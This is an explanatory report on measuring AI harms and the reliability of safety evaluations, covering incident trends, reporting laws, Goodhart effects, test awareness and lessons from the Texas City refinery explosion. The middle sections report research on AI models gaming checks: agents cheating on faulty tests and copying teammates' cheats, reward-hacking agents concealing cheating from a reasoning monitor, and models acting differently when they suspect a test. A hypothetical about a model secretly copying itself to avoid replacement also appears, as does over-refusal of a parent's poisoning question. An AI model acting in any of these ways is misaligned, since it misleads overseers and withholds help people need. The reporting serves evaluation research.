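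The same paper includes a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below an adequate standard 12.5% of the time. Yet Yu and colleagues estimate that the OpenAI model's potential for harm was about 14 times as great, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The failure rates are more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot, while the estimates of total potential harm are more useful to a health ministry deciding which company to call first.

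Estimating severity requires more factors, and each one can be wrong. To estimate what copyright violations might cost a chatbot with 1,000 daily users, Yu and colleagues multiply 3.65 million requests a year by the share that try to get round the model's defences (1%), a benchmark failure rate (0.6%), the chance of a lawsuit (0.2%) and typical damages ($31,591). The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten.

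The 0.2% is the weak factor because it is the number of copyright lawsuits divided by the number of takedown notices, and most copied passages in private chats never lead to a notice. With this figure, the calculation implies that a tiny platform would be sued roughly once every two years. The error is easy to find because Yu and colleagues set out every step, and those steps are missing from a single safety score.

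### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

The most complete attempt to separate harm from exposure with public data is by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They begin narrowly, asking in how many conversations a year a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them.

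No source gives the number of chatbot conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate it from other figures. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They divide these figures by ChatGPT's share of AI chatbot traffic, which fell from about 75% to about 60%, and take the 18% of users who are in the United States. That gives 34 million weekly American chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI has reported that about 0.15% of its users have such conversations in a given week. Applying that rate to every chatbot gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

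The share of bad replies also comes from OpenAI, which tested its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From those results, Mengesha and colleagues infer that ChatGPT's default model replied badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
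| Harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Harmful replies per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

So each conversation became safer, while the total number of harmful replies rose by two-thirds. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and someone who saw only those counts might have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to. Six of the 12 describe individual people, and the rest are reports of safety tests and articles about general patterns.

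The fall in the rate depends entirely on one company's tests of its own models. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so the 60% probably overstates how often ChatGPT replied badly to ordinary users, and the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. If the overstatement was the same in both years, it cancels out of the comparison. Extending the results to other companies is riskier, because most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, many of whom use companion apps such as Character.AI, and OpenAI's data doesn't show whether those apps improved.

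Suppose ChatGPT improved as OpenAI reported and every rival stayed at 60%. There would then be about 5 million harmful replies in 2025, and the rate per conversation would fall by about 30% from its 2024 level instead of 44%.

Comparing whole years also hides a fall in harm late in 2025. Under the paper's assumptions, about 31,000 Americans a week received a harmful reply in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%). The number rose to nearly 150,000 a week in July 2025, then dropped to about 29,000 in December (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). By these estimates, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by the end of 2025 the weekly total was back near its January 2024 level, with seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

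They sort each pair of trends into one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Measures for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue as before |

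Mengesha and colleagues classify chatbots and self-harm as mitigating. To express their uncertainty, they assume that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. They then draw many random values from those ranges and classify each draw. Of the draws, 58.6% are mitigating, 31.6% are unclassifiable and 9.8% are escalating.

With the stated ranges, the rate falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. Mengesha and colleagues give the four trajectories a combined weight equal to the difference, about 68%, and label the rest unclassifiable, so the weights are not the chances that the rate fell or rose. The 95% range for the rate in 2025 runs from 0.18 to 1.7 times its 2024 level, so a rise is unlikely but possible.

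The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. A mistake in the number of users would therefore change both figures and largely cancel out of the rate. Most of the real uncertainty in the rate comes from OpenAI's test results, because mistakes there would not cancel.

### Trends that public data can and cannot settle

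Self-driving cars have the best data. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes, and it recorded 537 involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. They give "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

The mileage for 2025 is a guess based on Waymo's share of the industry's driving, taken as the average of two figures, 49% and 68%. Using 68% alone would cut the total to about 137 million miles and raise the crash rate to 7.5 per million, still below the rate for 2024. This fall in the crash rate is stronger evidence of improvement than the Californian comparison with news reports, because companies must report these crashes whether or not journalists cover them.

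For three other harms, Mengesha and colleagues could not reach a classification.

The telecoms company Verizon collects data on cyberattacks from investigators and insurers. In that data, confirmed breaches at financial companies with 1,000 or more employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the records do not give the company's size, so the fall may reflect only a change in who sent in data. There is also no count of attempted attacks.

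Another was wrongful arrest after a mistake by facial-recognition software. The AI Incident Database has six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, but the 2024 entries describe between 15 and 71 arrests. State and local police run most of the searches and do not have to publish how many they run.

The last was investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to about 73,000 in 2025. But according to older surveys, only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a public body or consumer organisation. Nobody knows how many people see a fake video and ignore it.

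Two of these three harms are deliberate, and for both there is no count of failed attempts. A chatbot company knows how many conversations its users had, but criminals don't report their failed attempts to hack companies or fool people. This seriously limits the method, because many of the worst fears about AI concern deliberate misuse.

An incident count that misses some cases can still show whether incidents are becoming more or less common, as long as the share of cases recorded stays the same or can't change much. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that US reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. If that estimate is right, better reporting could raise the count by at most about 10%, so a doubling would mean that collisions had increased.

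### Japan's data breaches in October 2026

A recent surge in reports of unauthorised access in Japan shows how to reason about a count when nobody has measured how likely incidents are to be reported. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovery, according to *Double Trouble*, a Nippon.com article. The commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, then 830 in the first 16 days of October.

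The count had been rising before that. Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* gives 212 reports for July, 235 for August and 303 for September. Reports per day rose from between five and six in the spring to 10 in September and 52 in October.

If a change in reporting alone explained the ninefold rise in daily reports, the commission would have heard about at most 11% of breaches in the spring. Deliberate concealment on that scale seems unlikely. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*, the commission received 19,417 reports of all kinds of data breach in the year to March 2026, and many concerned hospitals and pharmacies that had given documents to the wrong person. Organisations that report a misdirected document probably do not hide nine in ten of the hacks they know about.

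But they cannot report a hack they have not noticed. @IT reports that Sakura Internet, a hosting company, found an anomaly on one of its servers in August and then discovered that intruders had accessed a sales database at some point between April 2023 and March 2026. If many companies checked their systems at once, they could uncover years of old intrusions in a few weeks. The commission may have encouraged such checks on 7 October, when it sent businesses a written warning about large leaks, as reported in ASCII's *相次ぐ不正アクセス、国が注意喚起 「基本的な対策」の徹底求める*.

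In UDN's *日本企業個資外洩頻傳 專家：無法斷定為同一波攻擊*, the technology chief of the security company LAC said the first wave of announcements was more likely due to companies' investigations and disclosures bunching together in late September than to a sudden jump in attacks. The commission had not yet published its October figures.

The size of the leaks is evidence against a purely administrative explanation. According to Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026), five leaks in August and five in September each affected more than a million people, compared with 22 in the first 16 days of October. If companies had only become more careful about reporting small cases, the number of very large ones would hardly have changed. Instead, the daily rate of very large leaks has risen about eightfold since September, more than the fivefold rise in all reports.

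A backlog of old intrusions could include large ones, but at least some of the large October cases were new. Hackers broke into the membership system of the restaurant chain Yakiniku King on 2 October, and three days later the chain's owner announced that the hackers had taken the details of more than 10 million customers.

Duplication is a better explanation for part of the surge. When hackers break into a service that many companies use, each company may file its own report. ASCII's *今年は情報流出が多すぎた！ あなたが選ぶ2026年の重大サイバー事件トップ5は？* (2026) lists 85 announcements by listed companies and their subsidiaries in the first full week of November, 56 of which stemmed from a breach of one email service. The commission has not said how many of its 830 reports share a cause.

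The company MM Research counts all leaks from the same outside service as one, according to Jiji Press' *外部サービスからの漏えい急増＝サイバー攻撃、１１月は全体の２割に*. TRT Haber's *Financial Times*, a summary of that newspaper's reporting, gives the company's October total as 193, up 138% from September. This 2.4-fold rise is about half as large as the rise in the commission's daily reports. Both counts rose sharply, although MM Research's also differs in relying on public announcements and covering the whole month.

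The increase also occurred in South Korea, where a warning letter in Tokyo cannot account for it. South Korea's privacy regulator received 1,019 reports of leaks from January to October 2026, compared with 447 in all of 2025, according to Segye Ilbo's *2026년 ‘개인정보 유출 신고’ 1019건…2025년보다 2.3배 폭증* (2026).

Successful attacks on Japanese companies most likely became much more common in October, though they increased less than the number of reports did. The commission could narrow the range of plausible increases considerably by publishing the date of each intrusion and grouping the reports that share a cause.

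The count does not show how much of the increase is due to AI. Officials and security experts suspect that attackers are using AI tools to find weaknesses faster, but @IT points out that the published facts about three of the largest cases disclosed in September show no sign of AI. The count also does not show whether attackers made more attempts or succeeded in a larger share of them, for the same reason that the attacks on financial companies could not be classified.

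### What the reporting laws will supply

Japan's count is informative because most companies that hold personal data must report to one regulator, which can then publish totals by month and by size. The AI laws now coming into force will not produce a similar count of harm caused by AI.

The European Union's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Providers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or policing, must report to national authorities. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the reports,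 and that the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would consider serious.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must report an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. Both laws apply to only a handful of companies and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither requires the companies to publish their reports, although California's emergency services office must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

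These laws should reveal some serious events that companies would otherwise have kept quiet, but they will be of little use for measuring trends because such events are rare. If a regulator receives an average of two reports a year, it will receive four or more in about one year in seven by chance alone, so a rise from two to four would be very little evidence that risk had increased.

The laws also do not require companies to publish denominators, such as the total number of conversations on a subject. The EU does require developers to collect data on how their high-risk systems and most capable models perform after release, which might include that number and the share of conversations that went badly, but it does not prescribe a method for analysing the data. The self-harm estimate was possible only because OpenAI chose to publish such figures in October 2025. As of May 2026, Google had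 not released the share of Gemini users who have conversations about self-harm, and none of these laws requires it to.

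## Whether test scores keep their meaning under pressure and after release

The estimate that chatbots handled conversations about self-harm better in 2025 relied on OpenAI's own tests. It holds only if a model that does better on the tests also does better with real users. Developers want good scores and can sometimes get them without making the model better with real users. A model may also behave differently once it is released.

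### Four ways a target stops measuring

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms by which this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies and used these mechanisms to compare failures in AI testing with failures in AI training.

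The regressional mechanism needs no bad behaviour by anyone. A test score is partly true quality and partly luck, so whoever picks the highest score tends to pick good luck too. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a chatbot and tests each on 225 harmful requests. The true share of safe replies averages 90% across versions, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The limited number of requests adds a random error with a standard deviation of about 2 points as well (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 225) = 0.02). Half the variance in the scores is therefore real, which makes their reliability 0.5, and

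expected true rate = average + reliability × (score − average)

If both quantities follow normal distributions, the top score among 20 versions will average about 95.3%. Only half of the top version's 5.3-point lead over the mean is real, so its true rate will be about 92.6%.

| Versions tested | Expected top score | Winner's expected true rate | Unsafe replies according to the score | Unsafe replies in truth |
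|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 91.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 95.3% | 92.6% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 97.1% | 93.5% | 2.9% | 6.5% |

Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, because it is safer than the average version. But a developer who tests 100 versions and publishes the winner's score will report less than half of that version's true rate of unsafe replies. The developer can correct this by testing the winner again on new requests, where its luck won't carry over.

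The overstatement is worse when the candidates are nearly equal. If the true rates had a standard deviation of half a point instead of two, only about 6% of the winner's lead would be real. This matters in practice because Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the best models well. They also note that only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

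In the extremal mechanism, a relationship that holds in the usual range breaks down outside it. Ordinary chatbots that refuse more harmful requests are usually safer. But if a developer keeps pushing the refusal rate up, the model may eventually refuse to tell a parent what to do when a child has swallowed pills, and its refusal score would still go up. Similarly, a program that always answers "unsafe" did well on R-Judge.

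In the causal mechanism, the score is correlated with the quality, but raising the score does not raise the quality. Careful chatbots often advise people to see a doctor, so a tester might count that advice as a sign of safe medical answers. A developer could then train a model to add the advice to every answer, which would raise its score without reducing how often it recommends dangerous doses.

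The adversarial mechanism involves someone who knows about the measure and has other aims. For example, a company could run ten safety benchmarks and publish only the three that make its model look best.

Ulurmak and Kurban warn that one cannot tell from a symptom alone which mechanism caused it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard, the agents kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer showed it. The failure could be extremal, in which case less training might have avoided it, or causal, in which case rewarding innocent-looking reasoning was a mistake from the start.

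### How often models recognise tests

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users, or worse if it treats a simulation as having no real consequences. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which made testing before release less reliable.

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model remarks in its written reasoning that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two such counts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw these remarks in up to a third of runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the system card published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model's rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

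A model can become better at recognizing tests while remarking on them less often. AISI asked two Anthropic models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of the tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, detected 45.5%. Yet *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone tracking only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of being tested.

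*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model remarks on being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. It reports similar rates for both, except on jailbreak tests. The comparison can expose a contrived test, but the report acknowledges that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

Li and colleagues instead showed 12 models 413 conversations from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every conversation, such as whether it was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. They scored each conversation by the fraction of answers that pointed to a test, then measured a model's skill as the chance that a random test conversation scored higher than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for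 Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models did better than their predecessors.

Some of this skill may come from the mix of conversations. About 76% of the test conversations were chats rather than agent tasks, compared with 56% of the real ones. A rule that labelled every chat a test and every agent task real would score about 0.60. The models clearly beat that, but by a smaller margin than they beat the 0.5 expected from guessing.

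The results also depend on which model wrote the replies. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues found that judge models from every company rated real conversations with Claude models as more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini models. They consider their method an upper bound on awareness, since a test is easier to detect when the model is asked about it. That assumes the models answer honestly, which no one has checked.

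### What models do when they suspect a test

*SayDo* (2026) reports tests of AI models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in half the episodes, testers would measure an unsafe rate of about 32%, although the rate without suspicion would be 39%. But suspicion may not be the cause, because an outrageous instruction might both make the model suspect a test and be easy to refuse.

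Researchers can test whether a pattern of activity inside a model causes a behaviour by steering, which means strengthening or weakening that pattern while the model runs. In 2025, Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem found that steering the patterns associated with test awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). In another 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues used steering to make a model behave more like it does in deployment, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

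These experiments are good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can distort its scores. But the effect Abdelnabi and Salem found varied in size and even direction between models, so testers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points from every safety score. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and having an internal pattern that researchers can steer may vary partly independently, so a model could recognise every test without behaving differently.

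### Answers and actions

Even when a model does not detect that it is being tested, it may not act as it says it would. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do or which action is right. A tester who draws conclusions about safety from the answers must assume that they predict how agents with tools will behave, and that behaviour in one real situation predicts behaviour in another.

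In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that it is about to be replaced by a version with more safety training, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent working inside a company would instead see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about an upgrade and a folder of files. Nobody would point out the dilemma or offer a choice of two answers.

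Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between the two cases. The agent receives far more information, most of it irrelevant, can take many more actions, and interacts with its surroundings over time. The model's internal processing may also differ when it plans a long task. Psychologists face a similar problem with personality questionnaires, which are valid only if people who give extraverted answers also behave like extraverts.

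The objection applies to some influential tests. In MACHIAVELLI, which Ren and colleagues used to measure behaviour, a model chooses from listed actions in a text adventure. The Future of Life Institute bases its grades for current harms partly on TrustLLM, another questionnaire-style test. The objection is weaker for AgentHarm, where the model has to carry out a task with tools.

In one *SayDo* episode, a model controlling a robot reasoned that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then poured the liquid as instructed. One episode does not show how often answers and actions differ, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept is still an open empirical question. Testers could help answer it by giving the same models matched questionnaires and agent tasks and checking whether the answers predict the actions.

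### Agents in groups

Tests of single agents may also poorly predict how teams behave. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests used to check their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by breaking the instructions and writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

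When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's work and whether it was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A low rate of cheating by individual agents can lead to a high rate in a team. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. The automatic check accepts the cheating agent's code because it passes the faulty test, and the other agents then see that the cheat was accepted.

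Some of the difference between lone agents and teams came from the instructions. Even before there was any work to see, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. A test of single agents could detect this effect if it used the instructions the agents will receive in deployment.

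Such a test would have more difficulty predicting how models respond to one another. When the record contained no accepted cheat, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents and 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated. When it contained one, 86% and 58% did. The first gap could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 78 agents, but the second is too large for that. A buyer who relied on the first pair of figures might pick gpt-4.1, the worse model in a team.

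Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, but that they can also learn how to cheat from the record, because even a rejected cheat shows code that passes the faulty test.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in every one. With only 84 cases, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 4%. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting.

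How much cheating spread depended heavily on the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results are strong evidence that published cheating rates for single agents may not apply to teams, but they do not show how often cheating spreads in real companies.

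### When companies change the threshold

A test result reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Several developers had promised to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds and safeguards were not ready. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned these promises.

According to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI can adjust its framework's requirements if competitors act differently, and its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind effectively dropped the pause commitments that were in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also retreated. The reviewers add that thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders often cannot tell what result would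 trigger stronger safeguards.

Changing the rule affects what the public can infer from a release, even if the tests are perfect. A release under a firm commitment implies that the company judged the model to be below the threshold or adequately protected, but under a conditional commitment, the company may have released it because a competitor was about to release something similar.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the change in February, it explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that a company acting alone would find the strictest requirements very hard, perhaps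 impossible, to meet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Test results are ambiguous, but that alone does not justify a looser rule. Anthropic could have kept the pause and applied it whenever tests failed to rule out serious danger. It says it took this precautionary approach to safeguards when results were unclear. The disadvantage of stopping while others continue therefore seems to have been an important reason for changing the pause commitment. In return, Anthropic promised public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, which give outsiders more information but do not oblige the company to stop.

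Other companies' replies to the index mostly raise different points. After the previous edition, an OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that safety was core to how the company builds and deploys AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Mistral, which came last in July, objected that the index's approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

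There are good reasons not to treat the grades as measurements of risk. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, and they received the four lowest grades. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so not answering lowers a company's grade directly and also leaves the reviewers with less evidence. Axios also notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

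The finding about weaker commitments depends much less on the panel's opinions, because readers can compare successive versions of the policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

### Tests that hold up better

Better test design can preserve some of the information in scores. Developers cannot train on private test questions. LiveBench, one of the benchmarks in Ulurmak and Kurban's survey, instead uses recent material, which is less likely to be in models' training data. But developers who repeatedly see their scores on a private test can still choose the version of a model that scored highest by chance, so the test's owner must limit attempts or keep replacing the questions.

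Outside evaluators can stop a company from publishing only favourable results if they are free to publish their own. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered to pay outside testers. Independent evaluators can still find a model hard to test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, a decision that was more informative than a reassuring score would have been.

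The best evidence for realistic tests comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations users had with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its real conversations. The simulated conversations raised about as much suspicion of testing as real ones, and far less than traditional tests did.

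When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For forbidden content, such as sexual material, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with a standard OpenAI test built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. On that content, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the standard test 54%, barely better than guessing. These percentages are consistent with 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, so neither is precise. Still, a company relying on the standard test would have learned little about whether its users would see more or less misbehaviour.

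The simulation's predicted rates and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. A high correlation was easier to achieve because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Assuming that each rate would stay the same also gave a good forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, about what chance would produce, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

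The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have cut the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

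The study also has limits that a better simulation would not remove. The same grader produced the forecasts and the outcomes, so any misbehaviour it cannot recognise is missing from both. Williams and colleagues changed their method after GPT-5.4 was released, although they finalised their predictions for it before looking at the real rates. Their data leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they do not cover much of the work in which agents could do damage.

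### Comparing forecasts with use

Developers could settle much of this dispute by registering test scores as forecasts before release, then comparing them with rates of misbehaviour in use. An outside body would hold the forecasts so that no company could revise them or publish only the accurate ones. People would need to check a sample of the automated grader's verdicts, and the forecasts would have to be more accurate than assuming that the rates will not change. The comparison should include agents working in teams with the instructions and tools they have in practice.

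Evaluators would need about 50 substantial changes in misbehaviour rates to distinguish a test that predicts the direction of change correctly 70% of the time from a coin toss. One developer might need years to observe that many, but several could do it sooner by pooling results. If ordinary benchmark scores passed, the distortions described by Goodhart's law would be tolerable for common failures. If only realistic simulations passed, regulators and buyers would have little reason to rely on the benchmark scores that companies publish now.

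Even a successful programme would cover only failures common enough to detect. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. A failure just below that threshold could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

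## Whether minor failures predict rare disasters

Nobody can directly measure the rate of a disaster that has never happened, so people concerned about rare AI failures look for more common events to count, most obviously minor failures. These warn only of disasters with the same causes, so a company can have very few minor failures and still be close to a disaster. Industrial safety experts argued about how often small and large failures share causes long before AI companies faced the problem, and some of the clearest evidence comes from an oil refinery.

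### Heinrich's ratio

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made the best-known case for counting minor accidents. He concluded that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many safety managers took this to mean that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents.

The reasoning is sound for accidents of a single kind. When someone slips on an oily floor, luck largely determines whether they are unhurt, bruised or left with a fractured skull. If cleaning the floor halves the number of slips, it should therefore halve all three outcomes.

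Heinrich's ratio described groups of similar accidents, but managers often applied it to all of a company's accidents together. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and prominent critic of Heinrich's work, pointed out that nobody can check the figures because Heinrich's original records are not available. Heinrich defined a major injury as any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, which could be far less serious than a death.

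Adding together different kinds of accidents can hide a growing risk of disaster. At a hypothetical chemical plant, one fall in 1,000 kills someone, and an explosion would kill 15 people. The chance of an explosion is 2% in the first year. By the second year, the company has halved the number of falls, but neglected pipes leak twice as often and the chance of an explosion has doubled to 4%.

| | Injuries, year 1 | Expected deaths, year 1 | Injuries, year 2 | Expected deaths, year 2 |
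|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 100 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Leaks and explosions | 2 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Total | 102 | 0.40 | 54 | 0.65 |

Injuries fall by nearly half while expected deaths rise by more than 60%. The company would probably win a safety award.

### The explosion at Texas City

Something similar happened at BP's refinery in Texas City. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its full investigation report in March 2007.

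On 23 March 2005, workers restarted a tower that separates light liquids from heavy ones. They pumped flammable liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm also failed. The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves. The liquid ran through them into a drum and shot out of a 113-foot stack, forming a cloud of vapour that an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers and injured 180 other people.

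In July 2004, BP's Texas City refinery reported to a senior executive that its injury rate was its "best ever". On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion there, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might also be the best ever. Three workers had died at the site in 2004, but BP's injury rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. That rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004.

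BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told the CSB that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

Other numbers were getting worse. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, reported 399 leaks of oil, gas or other material from the refinery's equipment in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The refinery had also become slower to fix known problems with process safety, which is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. It completed 95% of these repairs and other actions on time in 2002 and 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the rate had fallen since BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses.

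The Baker Panel explained why injury rates did not reveal the danger. Most refinery injuries come from falls, strains and vehicle accidents, and explosions are so rare that they hardly affect the figures in a normal year. A low injury rate therefore shows that a company is managing everyday hazards well, but it provides almost no information about whether the relief valves work.

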